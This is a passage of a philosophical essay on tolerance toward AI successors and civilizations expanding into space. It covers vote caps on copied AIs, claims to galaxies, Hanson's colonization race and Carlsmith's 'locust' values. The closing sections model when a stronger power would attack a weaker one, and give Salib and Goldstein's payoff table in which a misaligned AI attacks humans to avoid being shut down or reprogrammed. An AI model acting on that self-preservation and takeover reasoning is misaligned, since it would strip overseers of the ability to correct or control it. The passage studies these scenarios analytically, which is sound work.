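- It could limit how fast AIs reproduce.
- It could require new AIs to vary randomly in their political outlook, or require their makers to give them basic liberal values.

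They would write many of these rules into the constitution so that a temporary majority could not repeal them. They compare this to the American Bill of Rights, and they compare the weighting of votes to the United States Senate.

Suppose a cap limits AIs to 20 percent of the vote. If there are 100 million human voters, AIs can together cast the equivalent of 25 million votes. Each AI has a full vote until there are more than 25 million of them. If there are a billion, each has a fortieth of a vote, and further copying cannot reduce the human share. Copying can still reduce the influence of other AIs. If an AI copied itself until it made up nine tenths of the AI population, it would control nine tenths of the AI vote, and AIs that had made no copies would lose nearly all their influence.

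Shulman and Bostrom mention a rule under which anyone who copies himself must share his vote with the copies. A million copies of one AI would then have one vote among them, so copying would bring no political advantage. However, the rule is unfair to a copy that has lived its own life for thirty years and now disagrees with the others. It also does not stop a company from making a million different minds that all favour the company, so it would need to be combined with another rule, such as random variation or a cap.

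Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* calls some of their propositions too conservative and too human-centered, because they adapt the spirit of human rights declarations to a world in which the concepts behind those declarations may not survive. The fission-fusion monster gives this criticism some support, because all the voting remedies assume that officials can tell where one mind ends and another begins.

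### Whether the rules single out a group

Shulman and Bostrom propose a useful test for laws that limit only AIs, which seem to violate liberal neutrality. They ask whether humans would accept the same rule for themselves if they had the same abilities. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit the practice or make parents prove that they could support their children. If people could duplicate themselves, countries would surely change their constitutions to stop candidates from winning elections with the votes of their own copies.

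By this test, limits on copying can be neutral in justification, because their purpose is to stop anyone from manufacturing a majority, whatever the copies value. Like Patten's playing field, the limits would not be neutral in effect, because beings that reproduce slowly would lose nothing.

A legislature could show that this reason was sincere by writing a general law that applies to anyone who duplicates a voter, including an uploaded human. A cap on the votes of AIs would cover an AI that has never made a copy and leave out a human who has made a thousand. The cap may be simpler to enforce, and it may be the only rule that works in an emergency, but it singles out a group.

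Denying the vote to an AI that repeats its principal's wishes seems reasonable if the AI is little more than a tool, but is much more troubling if it has a mind of its own. Opponents of votes for women used to argue that a wife would only repeat her husband's vote, and law-abiding citizens who vote as their priest tells them can still vote today. The supposed difference is that someone designed the AI to agree, but officials would have to decide whether it agreed with its maker because it had no views or because it had thought about the question and reached the same conclusion.

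*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes the kind of case in which a mistake would matter most. Emma, an imagined AI, has a mind much like an ordinary adult human's. She is not allowed to vote, own property or make contracts, so she cannot influence the laws and economic arrangements she lives under. Her makers also prevent her from forming political opinions, because they want a product that offends no customers. If the law gave votes only to AIs with independent views, a company could keep Emma from voting by preventing her from forming any.

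Bostrom and Shulman reply that two beings can have the same moral status without having the same political power. They suggest that a state could limit the power of illegally made copies to remove the incentive for making them. This may be justified, but it burdens the copies for someone else's crime. It would be fairer to stop the maker before the extra voters exist, which is an argument for limiting reproduction.

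The voting remedies would not restrict the paperclip sect, because its members are human and it grew by having children and persuading people. This is the right result, since the sect has not manufactured voters. A liberal state would not normally cap the votes of a religious community with large families, however worried its neighbours were.

The remedies also do not limit the group's wealth, and a group that owned nearly everything could dominate without many votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

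Goldstein and Salib say democracies can respond to concentrated wealth by breaking up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil, and by taxing the rich and giving the money to others. The sect consists of millions of separate owners who happen to want the same thing, so there is no monopoly to break up. Taxes would work better, as long as other people had the votes to pass them. Once the sect had a majority, passing such a tax would require votes from its own members, who would pay most of it.

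A permanent majority also weakens Goldstein and Salib's argument that democracies correct their mistakes. They argue that losers accept an election because they expect a chance to win a later one. People who knew that the sect would win every future election would have no such expectation, even if the count was honest.

### Good institutions and good people

Goldstein and Salib disagree with Carlsmith about how much depends on what powerful people want. They cite his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, in which he assumes that the future will be good only if some real power belongs to agents who are trying to make things good, or who at least care about what is good. In their view, liberal institutions can produce a good future even if the people in them are selfish, since even a baker who cares only about money has to bake bread that somebody wants to eat.

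For the same reason they are less afraid of *lock-in*, in which one set of values permanently controls the future. They believe lock-in would require a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist largely to prevent one from forming. They add that locked-in values might not be so bad if the people who held them took part in efficient and well-governed markets.

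The paperclip future tests this claim well. Its markets work perfectly, every sale makes both sides better off, and no one violates anyone's rights. Markets move resources to whoever will pay the most, and the sect has the most money and wants the steel. If welfare consists in people getting what they prefer, the society is doing extremely well, yet Carlsmith thinks it has wasted almost everything.

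Goldstein and Salib concede that their case depends on that view of welfare, because the economic theorems they rely on are about satisfying preferences. Other theories hold that lives go well because they contain particular goods, such as pleasure, art or friendship, whether or not anyone would pay for them. Goldstein and Salib write that lock-in might be more worrying on these theories, because what markets supply efficiently could systematically differ from what is good for people.

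This concession is important because many people do not think that people always benefit from getting what they want. Shulman and Bostrom mention a well-known example of a preference that some philosophers disregard, a man's obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. It seems at least as doubtful that a sect member would benefit from getting one more galaxy of paperclips that neither she nor anyone else will ever see.

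The 99.99 percent compromise leaves humans with a tiny share, much as the paperclip future leaves one for everyone outside the sect, and in both cases that share could support wonderful lives. Shulman and Bostrom can call their compromise an excellent result because the other 99.99 percent would support happy minds, whereas in Carlsmith's story the rest is metal. The people with the small share might be equally well off in either future, so Carlsmith's verdict has to depend on the value of what fills the rest.

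Carlsmith therefore seems right about the extreme case. Markets and elections can combine what people want in clever ways, but if nobody with money or votes wants joy or friendship, no institution will reliably supply them. Goldstein and Salib are more convincing about ordinary cases, where almost everyone wants some of these things for themselves and their families, and where a group that seized power to do good would be more dangerous than a selfish electorate.

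The two views also largely agree on how to treat a lawful paperclip sect while it is still small, and neither would let the state suppress it. Carlsmith would add that people who care about joy and beauty should try to remain rich, numerous and persuasive, because liberal rules protect their right to compete but don't guarantee that they will win.

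## Settlers that would consume all the resources of space

The lawful paperclip makers had to buy their steel, but nobody owns the stars beyond the solar system, so a civilization that wanted them would have no one to pay. Suppose a successor sets out to use up every galaxy it can reach, but leaves the Earth alone, keeps its promises and never enters settled territory. By the time humanity's descendants are ready to travel, there is nothing left within their range. Many of them would feel cheated, but it is hard to identify anything the successor took that belonged to them.

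### Whether anyone can own a galaxy

Besides his work on toleration, Locke wrote the best-known account of how people come to own things that nobody owned before. He reasoned that each person owns his labour, so someone who gathers apples in the wood has mixed his labour with them and made them his. The gatherer needs nobody's consent, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left in common for others. Philosophers call this condition the *Lockean proviso*.

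*Owning Asteroids* (2026) applies the theory to mining. Miners gain some claim to an asteroid by turning it into a productive mine. But if mining is profitable, they have a reason to take as many asteroids as they can, so it matters a lot how many the proviso lets them take.

Ord estimates that twenty billion galaxies are reachable. A civilization that settled a thousand of them would leave almost everything for others, while one that settled them all would leave nothing. The proviso doesn't specify how much a civilization may take between these extremes. Applied strictly to a finite stock, it may forbid settling even the first galaxy. Whoever takes the last galaxy leaves none for the next comer, so she may not take it. But then whoever takes the second-last leaves only a galaxy that nobody may take, which is no better than leaving none. The same reasoning applies to each earlier settler,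 back to the first.

Nozick's version of the proviso is weaker. According to the trade site New Space Economy, it requires only that the taking not worsen the situation of others. A settler could then take even the last galaxy, as long as everyone else was at least as well off as if it had stayed unowned. The settler might meet this condition by sharing a few useful inventions.

This makes the successor's position much easier to defend. People who could never have reached a distant galaxy lose nothing when someone else takes it, so Nozick's condition protects the weakest parties least. It would give grounds for complaint to a human expedition with half-built ships, but not to a village with no space programme. New Space Economy describes a similar dispute about the solar system. Only rich spacefaring countries and their companies can reach the asteroids, even though there are millions of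 them, which suggests that there is plenty for everyone.

Locke's second limit is that people may take only as much as they can use before it spoils, because nobody has a right to waste what others could have used. This limit is hard to apply even to a civilization that burns galaxies for the sake of burning them, because it could answer that burning is its use for them. Calling this waste while allowing a rival to use up a galaxy on concerts would mean ranking the two ways of life, which neutrality forbids. The first limit avoids this difficulty because it concerns only how much is left for others, so a liberal can defend a cap on everyone's share more easily than a ban on waste.

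Existing law is not much help. The Outer Space Treaty, the founding document of space law, prevents states from claiming sovereignty over resources in space. As Bennett explains in *Property Rights in a Vacuum*, the treaty does not address whether companies may claim them, and the American Space Act treats this omission as permission.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Settlers who began with modest aims might still end up consuming whatever they could. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, reached this conclusion while trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. In his model, *seeds* (small colony ships) land at *oases* such as stars, grow into colonies there and launch more seeds. The model depends on a few assumptions:

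- Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so the first to land keeps the oasis. Hanson ignores differences in what it costs to defend one.
- Colonies decide for themselves how to behave, and their values vary or mutate.
- The process lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to take over the frontier.

A colony that has gathered resources *R* uses a fixed amount *F* for a launching facility and *C* for each seed, so it can launch *N* = (*R* − *F*)/*C* seeds. Many die on the way, for example by colliding with dust. If one in every *A* seeds survives, each colony founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average.

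Suppose that each frontier colony launches 2,000 seeds and one seed in 1,000 survives, so each colony founds two others. A more impatient colony could launch earlier, with resources for only 1,000 seeds. It would still replace itself, and its descendants would pull ahead of the patient colonies and take over the frontier. They would then face the same pressure from colonies more impatient still. This stops only when *N*/*A* has fallen to 1, meaning that each colony founds just one other and has no growth left to trade for speed. Hanson's first result is therefore that, at a stable frontier, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another colony.

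Frontier colonists would also devote enormous resources to tougher ships. If the risk of destruction is constant over each stretch of the journey, halving that risk replaces *A* with its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then worth as much as a million seeds twice as tough.

Even if no colonist values speed at first, those with other priorities fall behind, and those who remain in front mostly value whatever keeps them there. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences try to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling into charcoal and ash.

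The first wave of Hanson's settlers mostly leaves behind resources that cannot support fast growth, much as a wildfire leaves slow-burning trunks. A slower wave might come back for them. The settlers therefore waste a great deal but do not consume everything.

Selection also needs many generations to have much effect, and settlement may not involve many. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model in which settlers travel very long distances, using limited resources and passing through few generations. But that model is not optimized for speed, so competition between the settlers might change their behaviour. Digital colonists could also check copies of their values against one another and correct errors, which would make mutation far rarer than it is in living things.

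Hanson (2008) argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they can agree on rules before they scatter, they may avoid a race to consume the resources of space.

### Rivals who want something and rivals who want the fire

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is a *negative-sum* race, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. Hanson's race can be negative-sum, and so can an arms race between two countries that would both prefer smaller armies.

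In an example with invented numbers, humans and a paperclip maximizer compete for a hundred galaxies. If both hurry, each reaches fifty, burns twenty as fuel and keeps thirty. If both take their time, each keeps fifty. If only one hurries, it reaches eighty, burns twenty and keeps sixty, while the other gets twenty. Each side keeps more by hurrying, whatever the other does, but both would keep more if neither hurried than if both did.

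Humans can therefore bargain with the maximizer, even though they have no aims in common. It can't turn galaxies burned for speed into paperclips, so it would sign a treaty against burning them if it could trust the humans to keep it. Each side would need some way to check on the other. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many races of this kind, partly because better technology may make commitments easier to trust.

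The second problem would remain even if everyone who wanted to coordinate could do so. It concerns the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. Under this assumption, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer could gather resources in the same way, and the two would differ only in what they finally built.

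Carlsmith's main example of how the assumption could fail is a civilization with *locust-like values*, which seeks growth and fast consumption of resources for their own sake. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Humans and the maximizer would both find that absurd. They could copy the strategy, but they would destroy the resources they came for.

In the hypothetical race for galaxies, locusts would judge the outcome by how many they burned. They would burn every galaxy they reached, and a treaty against burning would offer them nothing in return for stopping. They would be just as happy with an arms race, because they enjoy building weapons. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard.

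Locusts and their neighbours might still agree on a border. Locusts that expected to lose a war might prefer a secure half of the galaxies to fighting for the rest. But once they had used up their half they would want the other, so the agreement would last only as long as their neighbours could defend the border by force. Forst's coexistence conception describes this kind of peace, which depends on the balance of power.

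Good agents might have other disadvantages. They may refuse to lie or steal, and may need to protect fragile human bodies. They may also spend time and resources making sure their descendants keep their values, or stop to think whether a strategy is wrong while a less careful rival uses it. A commenter on the talk adds that a race to launch space probes early would put reflective people at a particular disadvantage.

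However, bad agents can also have scruples and weaknesses. A questioner at the talk raised this point, and Carlsmith admitted that his argument is slightly unfair because he gets to choose the opponent. Locusts are the worst case almost by construction, since he made them love what everyone else would agree to avoid. Some possible set of values very likely has an advantage over human ones, but that does not show that a dangerous set will ever arise.

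Carlsmith still worries, for a reason close to Hanson's. An agent that comes to value growth for its own sake, and not just for what growth lets it do, may compete slightly better, so competition can gradually push ordinary values in that direction. Another questioner pointed out that no full locusts exist today and that the first would probably be "half-locusts". They would be harder to recognize. A company that expands for the sake of expanding is slightly locust-like, but people don't generally consider that enough reason to shut it down.

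### What a 1 percent advantage is worth

The value of extra speed depends on where the rivals start. In a simplified example, two civilizations set out at the same time, travel at constant speeds through space that is not expanding, and settle each galaxy instantly, but one is 1 percent faster.

If each expands into its own region, the faster one reaches 1 percent further in every direction. Volume grows with the cube of distance, and 1.01³ is about 1.03, so it gains about 3 percent more space. (Hanson uses the same relationship when he notes that a wave travelling at less than 79 percent of another's speed covers less than half the volume.)

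Now suppose both civilizations start from the same place and race for the same galaxies. At half the speed of light, the slower one takes two billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away. The faster one, traveling 1 percent faster, arrives about twenty million years earlier. If the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, the faster civilization gets that one and every other galaxy they are both trying to reach.

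Most cases fall between these two. If the rivals start some distance apart, the slower one still gets the galaxies near its home and those on the side away from its rival. If it is 1 percent slower, its territory extends about a hundred times the starting distance between them before the faster one closes in around it. For rivals that start ten light-years apart, that is a thousand light-years, a small part of the Milky Way. For rivals that start a billion light-years apart, it is further than anyone will ever be able to travel, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Those two would divide the accessible universe fairly evenly.

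On these assumptions, distant alien locusts threaten human expansion less than locusts from Earth do. A successor would start from the same place as everyone else and could contest every galaxy.

Optimists about strategy-stealing can reasonably reply that better aims should hardly slow a ship down, because instructions to build something worthwhile at the end take up very little room compared with the engines, fuel and navigation data. If the instructions reduced the ship's speed by a trillionth, it would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. A patient civilization could therefore copy the locusts at first, then use its galaxies for other purposes once it could reach no more.

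This strategy works only if the reachable universe is finite and the colonists remember to stop after billions of years of racing. Even then, in the worst case, the civilization would have to burn everything along the way. If it burned all the galaxies in the inner nine-tenths of the distance and kept those in the outermost tenth, it would save about 27 percent of the total (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). That is much better than nothing, but a treaty with a paperclip maximizer would have saved nearly all the galaxies.

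### The expected loss

How much other civilizations could lose to locusts also depends on how easily territory in space can be defended. Space has *defence dominance* if holding territory is much easier than taking it. In that case, locusts could reach empty galaxies before other civilizations but could not drive them out of settled ones. Without defence dominance, other civilizations would have to spend more and more of their resources on weapons just to keep what they had.

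Carlsmith reports that people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, and their confidence surprises him. The distances between stars do seem to help the defender, since an attacker has to carry its army across them while the defender has a whole solar system to draw on. But nobody has experience of such wars, and the weapons may be nothing like those we know.

The commenter on his talk puts the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80 percent. From this the commenter infers that letting locusts do as they liked might lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. The arithmetic is simple:

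expected loss = (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.2

The zero means that locusts cause no loss if defence is dominant. That holds only if they reach hardly any galaxies before anyone else, since defence dominance would also protect what they had already taken. If they reached a tenth of the galaxies first, the loss would be (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 1), or 28 percent. The one means that they destroy everything of value if defence is not dominant. If the world they made were 30 percent as good as the alternative, the original figure would fall from 20 to 14 percent. If it were full of suffering and worse than an empty universe, the figure would rise above 20 percent.

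Carlsmith thinks a locust world might be less bleak than its name suggests, and he came to regret the name because it makes a civilization sound like a pest. Locusts would probably have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and defeat intelligent rivals. They would also be conscious if consciousness comes with any sufficiently sophisticated mind. They might take a constantly changing variety of forms, somewhat like animals in nature today, which people also have mixed feelings about. He is less hopeful about beauty and kindness to the weak, and he thinks people should not simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be terrible.

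The possibility that locusts are conscious also affects what others may do to them. Destroying them would harm nobody if they were mindless, but if they are conscious, it might kill billions of people who had not yet violated anyone's borders.

Defence dominance may not be enough either. The same commenter mentions *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything the collapse reaches. If a civilization with few resources could trigger this, a strong border would not protect against it. The commenter also agrees that humans would need serious precautions wherever defence was not dominant, or wherever they were unsure whether it was. The 20 percent is therefore a poor argument for doing nothing, though it suggests that the danger may be small enough for some forms of prevention to be worse.

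### The price of restraint

Carlsmith lists possible restraints, including bans on creating agents with locust-like values and limits on space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military power. These restraints frighten him and remind him of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

Restraints could easily go wrong. People who favour more control tend to imagine the best version of it, but they may get something totalitarian or just stagnant, like a guild that prevents outsiders from trying anything new. Stopping all dangerous competition might also be impossible, because it would take extraordinary foresight and the restraints would have to keep working as people learned and changed. Even so, Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on locusts.

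A questioner suggested allowing every set of values except the locusts'. If locusts were the only problem, this would leave almost everyone free, and Carlsmith agrees that a narrow ban would help. But the ban would be hard to enforce. A civilization could claim to want galaxies for music, then consume them once it arrived. Values might also change after departure, and a message takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no central government could respond in time. It would have to send guards with every ship or make the colonists' values unchangeable before they left. A liberal who accepted either measure to prevent a world of locusts would give up much of what she was trying to protect.

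Governments could do better by regulating conduct at the start. While everyone still lives in one solar system, inspectors could watch the relatively few places from which anyone could launch an intergalactic ship. A rule against burning resources merely to get ahead would apply to humans, paperclip makers and locusts alike, and nobody would need to examine anyone's beliefs to enforce it. Like the limits on copying voters, this rule would be neutral in justification but not in effect, because only locusts would lose what they cared about most.

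Whoever controlled the launch sites could still use that power to keep all of space for itself, just as governments have used powers meant for suppressing enemies of freedom against ordinary rivals. How much power the inspectors need again depends on defence dominance. If territory is easy to hold, they can let a few locusts escape and rely on other settlers to defend their own territory. Otherwise, the locusts from one escaped ship might consume everything, so the inspectors could never relax their checks.

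### Equal shares or property rights

Even if no settlers try to consume everything, someone has to decide how to divide the resources of space. The philosopher William MacAskill has warned that the division may in practice follow "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company grabs the resources first keeps them indefinitely. He and Fin Moorhouse (2025) worry that a tiny number of people could end up in control. According to Goldstein and Salib, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise several alternatives without endorsing any, including collective ownership, a ban on developing space, and equal shares for all present and future people.

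Equal shares are appealing under the Lockean proviso because nobody could complain that others had left too little. If the eight billion or so people now alive divided Ord's twenty billion galaxies equally, each would get two or three. A locust could then consume only its own share. Future people complicate the scheme, since a mind that could copy itself a million times might claim a million more shares. The scheme would therefore also need the limits on copying that Goldstein and Salib suggest for elections.

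Goldstein and Salib prefer property rights and trade, arguing that the initial distribution of property need not determine the final one. Andrew Carnegie had a huge early advantage in steel, yet the company that grew out of his business does not dominate the world market today. Owners sell property to people who can make better use of it, and an owner who holds out for a higher price encourages others to invent a substitute.

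They expect both common ownership and very fragmented ownership to reduce growth. Nobody has much reason to improve a resource that everybody owns together, and if ownership is split into tiny pieces, a single stubborn owner can block a project that needs all of them. They think clear, medium-sized bundles of property tend to work best, even when people get them by being the first to seize them.

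The comparison with steel is weaker in space. If one civilization owned nearly all the reachable matter and energy, nobody could invent a substitute. Governments broke up Standard Oil because they were stronger than it was, but no government would be stronger than a civilization that held most of the galaxies. Locusts would also burn the resources before a buyer arrived, rather than hold them for a better price.

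Trade could also run out if both parties value each additional galaxy as much as the last and do not care when they get it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that any exchange of galaxies that helps one party must then hurt the other. Goldstein and Salib answer that the parties can still gain by specializing. One could work on propulsion while the other found better ways to turn matter into computers, and by sharing the results both could reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. This answer is convincing for humans and a paperclip maximizer, but sharing technology with locusts has a drawback, because better engines would help them burn more resources.

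Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case for property than for acquiring it by seizure. Under "seizers keepers", whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it, and this rule drives Hanson's race. If governments instead assigned tradable rights before anyone left, an owner who hurried to her galaxy would gain only slightly earlier use of it. She could also sell it to someone with faster ships, or join her neighbours in funding one expedition.

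Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce such rights against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. A government would have to check the seeds at launch or trust owners to defend their galaxies on arrival. Equal shares need the same enforcement, so whether anyone can enforce either scheme matters more than which one is chosen. The two schemes can also be combined by giving everyone an equal share at first and letting people trade.

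### Whether the tolerant should expand first

If nobody can enforce an agreement, tolerant people could try to reach the galaxies before anyone worse does. Even without rivals, waiting would mean losing some galaxies, because more pass out of reach every year. Waiting may also be difficult to arrange. MacAskill and Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. Goldstein and Salib ask whether this would require a ban on settling space. They also note that at 3 percent annual growth the economy would be about 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted to think before changing radically would have to stop growing.

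Some people who worry about AI have recently made a more general case for expansion. They argue that staying morally pure by refusing power is the wrong ideal, because it leaves the future to people who don't refuse it. They conclude that good people should take as much power as they can defend, both from outside attack and from corruption within. That condition is demanding, because a wise king who unites several countries may be poisoned by a tyrant, who then rules all of them instead of one.

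Defenders of this view cite the colonization of North America as their main historical example. They admit that it involved terrible crimes, including the forced removal of Native Americans on the Trail of Tears, and that the settlers should have done many things differently. But they think colonization was still worth it because it produced the United States and helped democracy survive.

Critics reply that the people who settled the continent were not spreading democracy. The colonies were founded long before the American constitution, and many of the colonists kept slaves. It is also unclear whether democracy needed the conquest, since its ideas had other sources and Europeans could have come to America to trade and live alongside its existing nations. A policy of letting good people conquer would also appeal to anyone who could convince himself that he was good, and conquerors have usually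 found that easy to do.

The critics' best argument is that a takeover isn't justified just because those who remain afterward approve of it. Most present-day Americans are glad that their country exists, but the people whose land it took would have judged it differently. One critic imagines that AIs push humanity aside and then hold a poll, in which trillions of them say they prefer their world to one where nobody had ever built AI. Few humans would accept this as a justification. The Super-Happies' appeal to the approval of people they had already altered has the same flaw.

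The most important difference between settling an empty galaxy and colonizing America is that the galaxy has nobody to drive out. Carlsmith thinks life is quite likely so rare that humans will never meet aliens. If he is right, tolerant settlers could expand a long way without wronging anyone in their path, though they would need to check carefully that nobody was there. European colonists often treated land as empty because its inhabitants did not farm it in the European way, and Locke's theory of labour helped them do so. Space settlers could make the same mistake if they looked only for their own kind of industry and overlooked minds that build no factories.

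The case for settling space early is strongest if territory there is easier to defend than to capture, because a civilization could then keep whatever it reached first and would have no need to attack anyone. The case is weaker if territory is easy to lose. Early settlers would then be spread thinly over a region that locusts could take from them, and they might be tempted to destroy every possible rival while they could.

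Tolerant settlers would also be subject to the proviso. If they took every galaxy to keep the locusts out, they would at first leave later civilizations as little as the locusts would. They could hold most of the galaxies in trust and offer a share to any newcomer that agreed to respect its neighbours' borders and not to burn its share for speed. Newcomers would have to rely on the first settlers to keep that promise for billions of years.

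## Stronger parties that would not return tolerance

Newcomers who accepted a few galaxies from the first settlers would have nothing to offer in return, and nobody could punish the settlers for breaking the deal. The reciprocity condition, that people owe tolerance only to those who return it or would, is harder to apply when one side is so much stronger.

Reciprocity can mean two things. Under reciprocity *as fairness*, people owe others what those others would give them if their places were exchanged. A beggar who would share his bread if he had any then has some claim on a rich woman's help, even if he can never repay her. Under reciprocity *as strategy*, people should give in order to receive, so the rich woman has a reason to help only those who can repay her or hurt her.

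Fairness and strategy usually favor the same conduct between equals, but they differ when power is unequal. A peaceful village has a fair claim to tolerance from the army camped outside it, but can give the army little strategic reason to respect that claim. If the army is intolerant, it has no such claim on the village, yet the villagers have strong strategic reasons to be polite to it.

### Hume's powerless creatures

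In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that "public utility is the sole origin of justice". He thought people have property rules because the rules are useful. If nature gave everyone everything they wanted, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours.

Hume then imagined a rational species living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to retaliate, however badly humans treated it. He thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duty of justice toward them. The creatures would have no rights or property that humans had to respect, and human compassion would be their only protection.

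If humans were the weak species, a family would keep its house only as long as a successor allowed it. Hume traces the duty to treat the weak humanely to sentiments that people have, so the family would have to hope that the successor felt something like compassion, and a paperclip maximizer might not.

Hume believed that humans already stand in this relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superior power tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to Native Americans, and that they threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. His example suggests that humanity is a weak protection without justice. It also shows that the strong tend to decide for themselves who is too weak to have rights.

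His other example, women, is more hopeful. He wrote that men acting together had enough force to keep women in something like slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of society's rights. If AIs disagreed with one another, a weak humanity might similarly find allies among them.

### Gauthier's bargain and those who cannot bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier developed a modern version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tried to derive morality from self-interest, as the set of restraints that rational people would accept to gain from cooperation. He argued that people who keep agreements with others who do the same will do better than cheats, as long as people can tell reasonably well whom to trust, because nobody will deal with a known cheat.

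Gauthier also uses a version of the Lockean proviso. Before two people bargain, neither may improve his position by making the other's worse, so a robber cannot start negotiations from what he has just stolen. But the proviso protects only people worth cooperating with. If a successor had nothing to gain from cooperating with humans, Gauthier's theory would give it no reason to spare them, because the theory includes no separate duty of humanity.

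Critics object that infants and animals cannot reciprocate but are still owed protection. Eggers, in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism*, describes a simple form of the objection, in which a theory based on agreement excludes everyone who cannot consent, including animals, people with severe and permanent mental disabilities, and perhaps small children. Eggers answers that this misunderstands the theory, because for Gauthier the agreement is purely hypothetical and nobody needs to be able to give actual consent.

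That answer does not explain why self-interested bargainers would agree to protect someone who has nothing to offer them. *Contractualism on animals (1)*, a set of lecture notes, explains why they apparently would not. It describes rational agents choosing rules to govern their dealings with one another. The notes reach the same result for T. M. Scanlon's theory, in which people look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. If those people may not rely on prior moral beliefs about animals, they will not agree to give animals basic rights.

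A defender of the contract can extend its protection to some of those it excludes. Babies grow up, and parents will insist on laws that protect them. People who love animals can bargain for laws against cruelty. But a baby's safety then depends on whether somebody with bargaining power happens to care about it, and humans under a successor would be in the same position. Others suggest keeping the contract for those who can cooperate and adding a separate duty to prevent the suffering of those who can't, which is close to Hume's division between justice and humanity.

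Most people are more certain that hurting a baby is wrong than they are of any contract theory of morality, which is a good reason not to make all protection depend on reciprocity. But an intolerant successor, unlike a baby, is able to return tolerance and won't. A liberal can therefore still require reciprocity from agents capable of it. Agents that fail to reciprocate lose only their claim to tolerance, and it would still be wrong to treat them cruelly.

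This limited condition would also protect a weak humanity that was willing to return whatever tolerance it received. But the condition would not restrain a successor that rejected it. Humans would then need to give that successor reasons of its own to leave them alone.

### What tolerance is worth to the stronger side

Suppose that two sides deal with each other repeatedly, and that mutual tolerance pays the stronger side 3 in every round. The stronger side discounts the future at 0.9, so it values a gain in the next round at nine tenths of the same gain now. (The discount can represent impatience, or a 10 percent chance after each round that the relationship will end anyway.) Tolerance is then worth

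3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9²) + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30

A purely self-interested stronger party will leave the weaker side alone if eliminating it would bring a one-time gain of 25. If the gain would be 40, the stronger party will attack, however well the weaker side has behaved. More patience can prevent this, because at a discount factor of 0.95 tolerance is worth 60 to the stronger party.

But patience favors tolerance only if the prize is a one-time gain. Suppose the stronger side could instead seize land that would yield 4 a round forever. The land is worth 40 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 80 at 0.95, and it is always worth more than tolerance. In that case, tolerance is better for the stronger side only if the weaker side contributes more each round than the stronger side could get from the same resources without it. The weaker side may well not contribute that much to an expansionist successor.

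A peace can also be temporary from the start. Suppose an attack would be worth 20 to the stronger side today but 35 ten rounds from now, because that side is still growing. It will not attack today. If it tolerates its neighbour for ten rounds and then attacks, it gets about 19.5 from tolerance and 12.2 from the attack, valued as of today. The total of 31.7 is more than the 30 it would get from permanent peace. The weaker side could learn very little about the eleventh round from ten rounds of good behaviour, and if it saw the attack coming, it might attack first.

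### Trade with AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also wrote *Liberalism Forever*, look for a way to change these incentives through law. They consider *misaligned* AIs, which pursue goals humans do not want. These AIs have what the article calls moderate power. They might defeat humanity in a fight, but they could also lose, and the fight would be destructive.

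Current law treats an AI as the property of the company that made it. A company would rather have a system that shares 80 percent of its goals than one that shares 40 percent, so it has a reason to switch off or reprogram the second. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these illustrative payoffs, the AI's first:

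| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The payoffs have the same structure as those in the race between humans and the paperclip maximizer for a hundred galaxies. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

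Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help much, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans could secure peace by granting AIs a right to be left alone, such as protection from being deleted or having their goals rewritten. Such a right benefits AIs at humans' expense, so humans will be tempted to revoke it.

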